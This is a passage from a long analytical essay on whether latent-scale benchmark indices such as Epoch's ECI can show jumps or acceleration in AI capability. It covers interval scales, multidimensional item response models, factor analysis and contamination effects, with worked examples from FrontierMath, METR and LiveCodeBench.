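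The index as a whole rose 16 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to the 15 that the trend predicts. The comparison isn't fully independent, because the index includes FrontierMath and Epoch has refitted the scale since the early table. Still, most of the rise looks like steady growth through the middle of a fairly ordinary score curve.

The items don't seem to be unusually clustered either. With a slope of 0.17, the frontier would take almost two years to go from 10% to 90%. This fits the wide range of problems in the main set. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes them as running from advanced undergraduate level to problems that challenge Fields medallists.

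Scores on Tier 4, a smaller set of exceptionally hard problems, rose much faster. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in one run. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra, or about one missed problem. Clustered difficulty would produce a steeper rise on a set whose problems are all meant to be very hard. But Epoch also corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, and OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. Of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved at least once over two runs, five were among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen, so access doesn't explain that earlier result.

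An earlier FrontierMath jump shows how much the test set-up can matter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best score at the start of 2025 as 2%, or 24% if OpenAI's o3 is included, but Epoch's own table lists the released versions of o3 at 10%. In log-odds, a jump from 2% to 10% is about 40% smaller than one from 2% to 24%.

Other mathematics tests from the same period are too small or too hard to show how much faster mathematics was improving than other skills. First Proof gives AI systems ten research problems at a time. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best system solved six or seven in June 2026. In October, First Proof (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems and ProofCouncil, a system built on it, solved nine. Each solved two more than its equivalent in the previous round, but with ten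 problems per round, the standard error of such a difference is also about two.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models on 68 problems that mathematicians had not yet solved, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. Even a large jump in ability could leave scores close to zero on problems this hard, so the result is weak evidence about whether one happened.

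Results outside mathematics also count against a general leap at GPT-6 Astra's release. It led the next-best AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, by only two ECI points, or less than two months of progress on trend. On Epoch AI's software engineering index, it scored 164 against Claude Fable 5.1's 167, while its mathematics index of 170 was a record. It performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge fell from 92% to 51%, but its accuracy rose by only four points. A leap in general ability should have produced large gains on all the tests that still had room for them.

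The strongest evidence of a real rise in mathematical ability comes from outside benchmarks. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) describes dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Faulty answer keys and leaked solutions cannot explain those results. Their sudden arrival is harder to interpret because open problems are also a filtered set, from which mathematicians have already removed everything they could solve. If many of the remaining problems lie just beyond the reach of the best mathematicians, steadily improving AI models would solve very few of them for years and then many in quick succession.

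## Is one unit on a latent scale the same amount of progress everywhere?

Anyone who claims that AI progress has doubled in speed, or that one release was a jump, is comparing distances on an ability scale. The comparison makes sense only if a unit near the top represents as much progress as a unit near the bottom. An item response model doesn't guarantee that units are equal in this sense, even if it fits the answers very well.

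### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Scales differ in how much we can change their numbers without changing what they mean. An ordinal scale records only order, like finishing places in a race, so we can apply any increasing function to the numbers and keep the same information. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the quantity measured. We can move its zero and change its unit, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but we can't stretch one part more than another. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so we can change only its unit, as when converting metres to feet.

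| Claim | Scale it needs |
|---|---|
| AI model B is more capable than AI model A | Ordinal |
| Capability grew twice as fast this year as last year | Interval |
| B is twice as capable as A | Ratio |

Percent correct is a ratio scale for the number of items solved, but not necessarily for ability. A pupil who gets six sums out of ten right has solved 50% more than one who gets four, but may not be 50% better at mathematics.

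### Stretching abilities and item curves together

Take any response model with item curves P_j(θ) and any increasing function h. Relabel each ability as φ = h(θ), and redraw each item's curve to match:

$$P^{*}_j(\varphi) = P_j\big(h^{-1}(\varphi)\big)$$

Rescaling each AI model's ability from θ to φ doesn't change its chance of answering each item correctly, because φ can be converted back to θ. The likelihood of the response matrix therefore stays the same too, so collecting more answers cannot provide evidence for one scale over the other.

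The Rasch formula gives a simple example. Let φ = exp(θ) and δ = exp(b). Then

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}} = \frac{\varphi}{\varphi + \delta}$$

An AI model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of answering an item with b = 0 correctly. In the new version, φ = e^θ = 2.72 and δ = e^b = 1, so the chance is φ/(φ + δ) = 2.72/3.72, which is again 73%. Both versions are equally simple, since adding one unit to θ multiplies the odds of success by 2.72 and doubling φ doubles them. But if θ grows by 0.69 units every year, φ doubles every year, so linear growth in θ is exponential growth in φ.

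The choice of scale greatly affects the size of jumps between models. Suppose four successive frontier models have abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 4. The table shows these abilities on the original scale, on the exponential scale, and as the chance of solving a Rasch item of difficulty 0, which also increases with ability.

| Scale | Four AI models | Three steps | Last step ÷ the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
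| θ | 0, 1, 2, 4 | 1, 1, 2 | 2 |
| exp(θ) | 1, 2.7, 7.4, 54.6 | 1.7, 4.7, 47.2 | 10 |
| Chance on one item | 50%, 73%, 88%, 98% | 23, 15, 10 points | 0.7 |

The last release is a moderate jump on the first scale, an enormous one on the second and a slowdown on the third.

An analyst can even straighten any rising progress curve by replacing each frontier model's ability with its release date. If the four AI models above came out a year apart, the analyst would relabel ability 4 as 3 and get three equal steps. Every item's curve would then have to be compressed between abilities 2 and 4. For example, the chance of success on a Rasch item of difficulty 3 rises from 27% to 73% between those abilities, and on the new scale this rise would take one unit instead of two.

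| Unchanged by any stretch | Changeable by a stretch |
|---|---|
| The order of the AI models, including ties | The relative size of successive steps |
| Which AI model overtook which, and when | Whether progress sped up or slowed down |
| How many months one developer took to reach another's level | Volatility |
| Expected scores on calibrated items | Gaps between group averages, and straight-line forecasts |

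If one step starts lower and ends higher than another, it is larger on every scale. This never applies to the steps between successive frontier models, because each step begins where the last one ended.

### Does a good fit earn an interval scale?

Some followers of Rasch argue that one unit on the θ scale is the same amount of progress everywhere. On this scale, all the item curves have the same shape and differ only in position. Given enough items of different difficulty, the only changes to the scale that keep the curves parallel are shifting its zero and changing its unit. The data could have contradicted this pattern, for example if hard items had steeper curves than easy ones. When the pattern holds, they say, the analyst has discovered an interval scale rather than chosen one. *The Five ‘S’s to Rasch Measurement* treats the move between the logistic and exponential forms as trivial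 because both preserve the same underlying intervals.

That defence is consistent, but it rests on the assumption that equal intervals mean equal changes in log-odds. On the exponential scale, the curves are stretched copies of one another rather than parallel, which is just as regular a pattern. A good Rasch fit shows that one quantity can summarise the answers and that log-odds are a convenient unit for it, but not that a unit of log-odds is always the same amount of progress in mathematics or programming.

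Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, recounts another objection, from Joel Michell, a critic of psychometrics. If every item has an exact threshold, the intervals disappear, because such items show only order. It seems odd that a measurement should lose its unit as its instruments become more precise. One possible reply is that a gradual item curve carries more information than a sharp one, since an analyst learns more from a 70% success rate than from a pass. But this works only if the success rate depends on ability. If it depends on how a question happens to suit an AI model's quirks, as Jo and Wilson suspect, the spacing of the scale comes partly from those quirks.

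Frederic Lord, a founder of item response theory, treated the ability scale as the analyst's choice. In *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* (1974), he found that harder items tended to have higher discrimination in six sets of test data, and showed that a suitable transformation of the scale removes this link. Suppose items near ability 0 have slope 1 and items near ability 4 have slope 2. Doubling the length of the upper part of the scale makes the slopes equal, but it also doubles every gain measured there.

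If analysts assume that success depends only on the difference between two numbers, they can sometimes use data to rule out a particular curve. Lewis notes that chess ratings once assumed a normal curve, and that their designers switched to the logistic curve because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmark scores are too noisy near 0% and 100% for a comparable test, so analysts can't yet use them to choose between the logistic curve and Ho and colleagues' cut-off straight line.

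### A reversal in school test scores

Education economists have shown that this problem can overturn published findings. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, begin with a test that can show only how many of three successive skills a child has mastered. Scoring the children 0, 1, 2 and 3 seems natural. But the skills might be reciting the alphabet, recognising letters and reading, and nothing makes each step equally valuable. In their example, 20 black and 20 white children take the test:

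| Skills mastered | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| One | 14 | 2 |
| Two | 2 | 14 |
| Three | 2 | 2 |

The gap between the group averages is 0.73 standard deviations with the natural scores. It vanishes if the second skill is worth almost nothing and is 1.20 if only the second skill matters.

Real data gave similar results. In a long-running American survey of mothers and their children, the reading gap on the published scale grew from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade. Plausible transformations of the scale that kept every child in the same order reversed that growth. In a second, nationally representative survey, they greatly reduced the growth in the early school years. Estimates of the gap at one time varied less with the choice of scale. Bond and Lang put the third-grade gap between 0.5 and 0.7 standard deviations, but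 its growth since kindergarten between zero and 0.6.

Measuring growth in a gap, like measuring an acceleration in AI progress, requires comparing distances at two places on the scale. But Bond and Lang compared averages of overlapping groups, whereas a frontier progress curve follows single AI models. This difference makes the order of frontier models more secure than the order of group averages, but it doesn't make claims about speed any more secure.

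### The argument that AI capability has "no good y-axis"

Lewis applied these objections to AI in August 2026. Lewis argued that a measurement can support a claim such as "progress is exponential" only if the score is proportional to what the benchmark measures, and that is in turn proportional to what people care about. Without this proportionality, scores can still rank models correctly, but the distances between scores don't show how much better one model is than another. For example, running speed helps a footballer, but nobody thinks a great player is better than an average one in proportion to their speeds.

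Lewis starts from two charts that look different but show nearly the same trend on different axes. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises in a fairly straight line, while METR's time horizons curve steeply upwards. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to the recent trend in METR's data.

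Treating time horizons as amounts of capability gives strange results. The gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, about seven hours, is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so that one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. Any quantity that keeps doubling has this property. Lewis suggests that the exponential may come from people rather than AI, because the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. If so, the logarithm of the horizon tracks difficulty more closely than the horizon itself does.

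The objection also applies to the ECI's straighter line. The spacing between ECI scores depends on assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same logistic shape and differs only in position and slope. Lewis doubts that chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks all relate to capability in the same way. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the AI models.

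Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point gain on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, and that a change in the trend's slope indicates faster or slower progress. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. A 10-point gain changes the log-odds on a given benchmark by the same amount anywhere on the scale, but people may not find equal changes in log-odds equally impressive. In an early comparison, Ho and colleagues estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had been more impressed by the earlier step. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later step less striking, or that sparse data had made the early estimates unreliable. The second explanation is plausible enough that the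 comparison is only weak evidence against Epoch AI's view.

Readers of Lewis's post mostly accepted the argument but disputed how much it matters. One said that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with it. Another pointed out that steady growth in the ECI and exponential growth in time horizons are the same finding in different units, as Lewis had also said. A third questioned using temperature as the model of a good scale. Two thermometers based on different physical effects can be calibrated to agree at 0°C and 100°C and still disagree elsewhere, and one degree matters far more to someone working near absolute zero than to a cosmologist. On this view, scientists settle on a scale because it helps them predict things, and AI researchers can do the same.

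Lewis is right that no fit can prove the units equal, but concedes that this doesn't make every stretch of the scale equally reasonable. People can often rank differences as well as levels. For example, they can tell that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. An analyst can test a claimed jump by asking how severely the scale must be stretched to remove it. A doubling of pace becomes steady progress if a unit after the change is worth half as much as a unit before it. To remove a tenfold jump, the analyst must compress one short section of the scale tenfold, which makes every benchmark's curve ten times as steep there. That would need an explanation, such as many benchmark builders having filtered their items against the same AI models.

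Distortions by a factor of two are harder to rule out. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes that are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. Lord's remedy would stretch the upper part of the scale until the slopes match, which would make recent progress look faster. Lewis instead suspects that the newer benchmarks favour skills that recent AI models have, and so exaggerate their gains. Lewis also says the newer benchmarks may simply distinguish better between stronger and weaker models, in which case the index needs no correction. We can't tell from the slopes alone which explanation is right.

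### When rankings hold but distances move

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows why it isn't enough to check a scale by removing some benchmarks and seeing whether the AI models stay in the same order, as Epoch and others often do. The paper estimates how fast the price of AI services fell once rising quality is taken into account. It places 782 AI models on a latent scale built from 64 benchmarks, then relates the logarithm of each model's posted price to its estimated ability and the month. The effect of the month is the price change at constant ability.

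Ten of the benchmarks, called anchors, link older and newer AI models. Zhu could test nine of them, and six showed signs of working differently for AI models released in different years. Test questions leaking into training data would cause this, but so could other differences between AI models from different years. When Zhu rebuilt the scale without those six, the ranking of 496 AI models by ability barely changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the price index changed a great deal.

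The first version of the paper estimated a fall of 0.49 log points, or 39%, a year. A revised version ends the period in July 2026, because the August prices came from a different source, and gives results for three ways of handling errors in the ability estimates.

| Treatment of errors in ability | Yearly fall, all ten anchors | Yearly fall, six removed | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
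| Ignore them | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Shrink uncertain estimates towards those of similar AI models | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Average over 20 plausible values per AI model | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

In the first row, removing the six anchors reduced the estimated fall in price from 59% a year to 32%. The average gain in ability over the period hardly changed, from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations, but the estimated price of ability fell by about half. An extra standard deviation of ability went with a typical rise in log price of 1.00 with all the anchors and 0.48 without the six. Moving the zero or changing the unit of the scale can't affect the price index, so the difference must come almost entirely from uneven changes in the distances between AI models.

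The size of the effect is less certain than the first version suggested. Under the third treatment, which Zhu had chosen in advance, the change could be zero. Zhu now considers that treatment biased towards understating the link between ability and price, but doesn't claim to know which of the three is correct. The result shows that a near-perfect rank correlation is no evidence that a scale's distances are stable. A measured acceleration in AI progress depends on those distances, as the price index does. The result doesn't prove that the six benchmarks were contaminated.

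### Outside anchors and several scalings

One response is to tie the scale to an outcome with units of its own. Bond and Lang, in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, replaced each test score with the average schooling eventually completed by children with that score. The measured gap between Black and White children grew quickly in the early years, but after Bond and Lang corrected for errors in the scores, it was large and roughly constant. This result applies only to a scale based on schooling, and a scale tied to earnings could have different spacing.

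For AI, METR's human completion times are one such anchor, and economic measures are another. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option because people already know why they matter. But they also reflect things other than ability, such as prices, habits and how quickly firms adopt new tools. One reader noted that if Anthropic's revenue continued on its current trend, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

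*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier LessWrong post, recommends using most benchmarks only to rank AI models and to record milestones, such as the first time one completes a given kind of task. Rescaling doesn't affect milestones because they depend only on order. Readers proposed two other scales. One would treat each benchmark as a set of contests between AI models and compute chess-style ratings, which ignore the size of each win. The other would report the percentage of people an AI model outperforms. Bond and Lang point out that percentiles are also a choice of scale, one that gives every step in rank the same value. Percentiles also can't show further progress once an AI model outperforms everyone.

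Adding more benchmarks can only partly correct for uneven units on a latent scale. A comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that if AI progress is linear, the ECI is more likely to show it as linear than the logarithm of the time horizon is, because the index draws on more varied data. More varied data does reduce the influence of any one benchmark's quirks, but it can't correct a distortion that affects all of them.

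Analysts can also report their results under several scalings and keep only the conclusions that hold under all the reasonable ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* partly does this by testing four measures of capability, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. It uses the logarithm because that makes the trend roughly straight. That choice is sensible for detecting a change in the doubling time, but the paper tests only one scaling of each measure. A fuller test would also stretch and compress each measure and report how much distortion makes the acceleration disappear.

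Forecast accuracy is another way to choose between scales. If straight-line trends in θ predict next year's benchmark scores better than straight-line trends in exp(θ), forecasters have a good reason to prefer θ. Bond and Lang tried a related test by choosing scales on which early scores best predicted later ones. On most of those scales the gap widened by third grade, but on one it didn't grow. The test also has to use new data, because an analyst who picks a scale for making past progress look straight can't cite the straight line as evidence that it was steady.

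## What happens when AI ability is not a single quantity?

A latent scale can mislead even if its units are equal, because it may combine several abilities in one number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture an AI model's capabilities, but assume for simplicity that it can. The assumption does little harm while all abilities improve together. But if developers improve one ability first, the shape of the progress curve depends on which benchmarks are in the pool.

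### Two abilities on one scale

Suppose AI models have separate coding and maths abilities, and each benchmark tests only one of them. If all the benchmarks have the same slope and none is close to saturation, a single index is roughly the average of the two abilities, weighted by the number of benchmarks for each. Suppose also that developers add two units of ability every year. They split the gain evenly in the first year, favour coding in the second and favour maths in the third.

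| Year | Gain in coding | Gain in maths | Index gain, 80% coding benchmarks | Index gain, equal mix | Index gain, 80% maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.36 |

Progress seems to speed up by 36% in the second year on the pool that leans towards coding, although progress in maths has slowed to less than half its earlier pace. For the same AI models, progress seems to slow down on the pool that leans towards maths.

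An analyst might notice the problem when the index predicts some scores badly. After two years, the best AI model has a coding ability of 2.6 and a maths ability of 1.4, and its ability on the coding-heavy index is 2.36. On a maths benchmark with difficulty 2.36 and slope 1, the index predicts a score of 50%, but the model scores 28%.

This warning sign appears only if AI models differ in their balance of abilities. If every developer had improved coding and maths in the same order, each index value would correspond to one level of coding and one level of maths. A single number would then describe every AI model perfectly, provided the benchmark curves could take any shape. A one-dimensional scale can therefore fit well even when the abilities are entirely separate.

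Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for why its index fits well. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they work on all of them because customers want AI models that can do everything. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but the difference matters for forecasts because in a contingent world a change in developers' priorities could change the trend.

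There is a little evidence for the contingent world. Epoch AI looked for the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation. The first, with positive weights on all its main benchmarks, captured about half. The second, which barely stood out from noise, contrasted agentic tasks with visual tests and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this second sum were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

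Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but they can't show whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at software engineering. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales each one to the level of the general index. A mathematics score above an AI model's general score means that the model is unusually good at mathematics for its general level. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that highly specialised models may get a low general score despite being very capable in their field, so a specialist breakthrough may never appear on the frontier curve.

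### Response models with several abilities

Multidimensional item response theory gives each AI model several abilities and each item a weight for each ability. With two abilities, the usual formula is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - d)}}$$

where a₁ and a₂ are the weights and d sets the item's difficulty. Psychometricians call this version compensatory, because strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other. If both weights are 1 and d is 2, an AI model with abilities 1 and 1 has a 50% chance, and so does one with abilities 4 and −2.

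In many real tasks, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. A brilliant programmer who misunderstands the request will still fail. A non-compensatory formula captures this by multiplying separate success curves for each ability. If both are Rasch curves with difficulty 0, the balanced AI model has a 53% chance of success and the lopsided one only 12%. On such items, years of progress in the stronger ability may barely move the score, which then climbs quickly once developers improve the weaker one. This is another way a score can jump without a sudden change in average ability.

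The extra abilities make the fit less certain. Under the compensatory formula, an analyst can replace "coding" and "maths" with their sum and their difference, adjust the weights, and get exactly the same predictions. The data alone therefore don't determine what the abilities are, so the analyst has to add assumptions.

A common assumption is that each item depends on a general ability and one ability specific to its benchmark. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) fitted this "bifactor" formula to more than 4,000 AI models on a public leaderboard of six benchmarks. A tenfold increase in an AI model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) went with a gain of 1.05 units in general ability but almost no change (−0.08) in the ability specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions. Instruction tuning added 1.82 units to the IFEval ability, while general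 ability was 0.22 lower. After the researchers adjusted for such influences, the ranking by general ability still correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's ranking, but only one AI model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

### A four-axis capabilities index

A Bayesian extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index, built in August 2026, uses four abilities and includes groups of people as test takers. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on the expert science questions of GPQA, while many AI models do the opposite, so no single scale can rank people and AI models correctly on both.

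The available scores filled only 6% of the table of test takers and benchmarks, and repeated runs of the fit at first gave different sets of abilities. The builders then required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every ability, and assumed that each new release in a family of AI models would probably improve on the last. With both assumptions, all ten runs gave the same four abilities, which the builders named after the benchmarks that depended on them most.

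| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-2, visual physics puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Probably above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, since nobody had tested them |

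The four-axis version predicted omitted scores far better than a one-axis version fitted to the same data. Part of that advantage probably comes from the human groups, which a single axis was bound to fit badly, so the result doesn't show that a fit to AI models alone would need four axes. The assumption that new releases improve also affects any trend drawn from the results, especially on axes with few recent scores. Four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on the agentic axis, which moved some forecasts of when AI will overtake people by months or years.

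### How many abilities do the scores support?

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, applied it to 96 AI model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Only one factor passed a standard test, which keeps factors stronger than those in random data of the same size. When Zhu forced the analysis to use three factors, the first still accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance in the scores of 156 AI models on ten benchmarks.

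Other researchers have found more factors. Zhu describes one study that found three among 29 AI models and another that found eight among 60. The number depends heavily on the rule for deciding which factors to keep, as well as on the AI models and tests.

Even a dominant factor could reflect something other than general ability. In *One Capability or Many*, release date explains about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505). Removing the date trend from every benchmark reduces the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty interval for this drop includes zero.

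Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is mostly a proxy for AI model size. This Oxford thesis used 4,395 AI models and 19 groups of reasoning questions. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the shared variation and was moderately related to the number of parameters (R² = 0.474). Kearns then built a "structured capabilities" model, in which size influences several abilities, which determine the log-odds of success after a correction for guessing. In this model, the largest factor's share fell to 41%, and the second had 36%.

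The thesis attributes this change to the inclusion of size, but its own comparisons suggest that converting the scores to log-odds broke up the dominant factor. When Kearns made the conversion and left size out, the two largest factors had 41% and 37%, almost the same split. The conversion doesn't always have that effect, since in Zhu's data it raised the first factor's share to 92%. The structured model predicted omitted groups of questions with a lower average error than a rival method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

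A factor can be real even if it correlates with model size. Children's reading scores rise with age, and older children do read better. Gains from building larger AI models are part of the progress that a progress curve measures. Controlling for size helps when the goal is instead to compare AI models of the same size.

### When items change their difficulty

A single scale also assumes that an item is equally hard for all AI models of the same ability. Psychometricians call a violation of this assumption differential item functioning, and they check examinations for it to find questions that are unfair to some group of candidates. For AI, the groups can be different developers or AI models from different years. The simplest version adds a shift δ to the Rasch formula:

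$$\ln\frac{P}{1 - P} = \theta - b + \delta G$$

G is 1 for AI models in the group of interest and 0 for the others. If δ is 0.5, the item is half a unit easier for that group than for other AI models of equal ability. Analysts can estimate these shifts only relative to other items, because if every item became one unit easier for new AI models, the answers would be the same as if their ability had risen by one unit. Analysts therefore need some anchor items whose difficulty has stayed fixed.

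Contamination, the leaking of test items into training data, is a shift of this kind. A hard item becomes easy for AI models that have memorised the answer. Suppose a benchmark consists of Rasch items with difficulty 2, and an AI model with ability 0 scores 12%. Its successor has the same ability but has memorised a fifth of the items, so it scores 30%. An analyst who assumes that the difficulties haven't changed would estimate the successor's ability at 1.1. If ability then really grows from 0 to 2, with the same items still leaked, the estimate rises only from 1.1 to 2.4. The leak makes progress look sudden at first and too slow afterwards. On a benchmark where the first AI model scored 88%, the same leak would raise the ability estimate by only about 0.25, so contamination distorts estimates more on hard benchmarks.

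Targeted training can have a similar effect without any leak. Training an AI model on thousands of problems in a benchmark's style makes that benchmark's items easier for the model relative to other tests, as instruction tuning did for IFEval. Items written after the model's release will expose memorised answers, but they won't expose this kind of training if they are in the same style, because the model has learned to solve such problems. To see how narrow the gain is, an evaluator needs a test of the same skill in a different form.

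### Level or shape: the CurveShift study

*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether recent AI models have simply become more able or have improved especially on hard tasks. It compares models from before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, which the paper treats as the start of the reasoning-model era. In METR's data, the fastest gains after that date came on much longer tasks than before. The table shows the yearly rise in success rate, in percentage points, by how long the tasks take humans.

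| Human time | Before | After | After, as predicted by one rising ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 26 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

A Rasch formula with a single rising ability reproduces most of the change. Success rates rise fastest on tasks whose difficulty is close to the AI models' ability, so the fastest gains move to harder tasks as ability grows. Success rates rose clearly faster than the formula predicted only on the longest tasks. METR's data aren't enough to explain this extra improvement, because newer AI models almost always ran with newer supporting software (scaffolds).

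Meng and colleagues therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems that AI models answer without a scaffold. They used 66 models and 1,055 problems, which had been labeled easy, medium or hard before the models attempted them. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone and held it fixed. Then they measured how much better the newer models did on the hard problems than this ability predicted. They couldn't reliably estimate the hard problems' discrimination at the same time, because it trades off against this difference, so they repeated the measurement with discrimination set to several values.

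If hard problems are assumed to be as discriminating as the others, the newer AI models had an advantage of 0.40 in log-odds (95% interval 0.16 to 0.67), enough to raise the success rate on hard problems from about 18% to 25%. With the researchers' own discrimination estimate of 0.83, the advantage was 0.74. It would vanish only if hard problems were about 22% more discriminating than the rest. The effect was somewhat larger when the researchers kept only problems published after an AI model's release, which that model can't have memorised. It also grew gradually.

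The effect is less certain for AI models in general than for the ones tested. Before a small correction for bias, it was 0.45, but it fell to 0.15 without OpenAI's models, and the interval that allows for differences between developers includes zero. The effect also depends on the anchor problems used to estimate ability. It was 0.72 with only easy problems and 0.32 with only medium ones. Strong AI models solve nearly all easy problems, so a few faulty problems or careless slips could make their ability look too low and their results on hard problems look surprisingly good. Some real change in shape is likely, but it is small compared with the general rise in ability, and the clean evidence covers only contest programming.

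### Rating what each item demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object to every method that estimates abilities from a population of AI models. Such methods work for people because human populations change slowly. The pool of AI models changes within months, and each new group of models can alter the factors, the item difficulties and the ability estimates for models already tested.

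*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* proposes instead to rate each item by what it demands. Its 18 scales cover demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and modelling other people's beliefs, and run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, and its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the agreed ratings of five people. An AI model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, judged only on items where no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge. Adding many more level-5 items would cut its accuracy on these questions from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Testing other AI models wouldn't change that score either.

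The atypicality scale rates how unlikely an item is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks and tests. It helps separate familiarity from skill, though it can't show whether a given AI model trained on a given item. The profiles also suggest that abilities can improve separately. Among the 15 AI models tested, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while logical and quantitative reasoning improved most in models trained to reason at length.

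The scales depend on the rubrics and the rater, not on the AI models under test. A different rater could assign different levels, and the step from level 3 to level 4 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Level 5 also includes everything harder, so the current ratings can't distinguish among the items that matter most for frontier models.

### How much one number predicts

The best argument for a single scale is that it predicts most results well. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

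Zhu tested this defence on four benchmarks of paid or agentic work, leaving out each one in turn and predicting it from the other 11. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with the methods that predicted best, but the simple average did better with methods based on decision trees. The extra factors also helped to predict the eight other benchmarks, so they captured more than a separate ability to do paid work.

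Much of this predictive success comes from comparing AI models of very different ages. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlations. A claimed jump, however, usually involves two frontier models released a few months apart. Their differences in specialisation can be as large as their difference in general ability, and this is where a single number is least useful for separating the two.

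## How uneven has AI progress been on latent scales?

Progress on a latent scale can be uneven in two ways. The trend, which is the average pace over a long period, can change, and single releases can jump above the trend. Errors in the scores can look like either, especially jumps.

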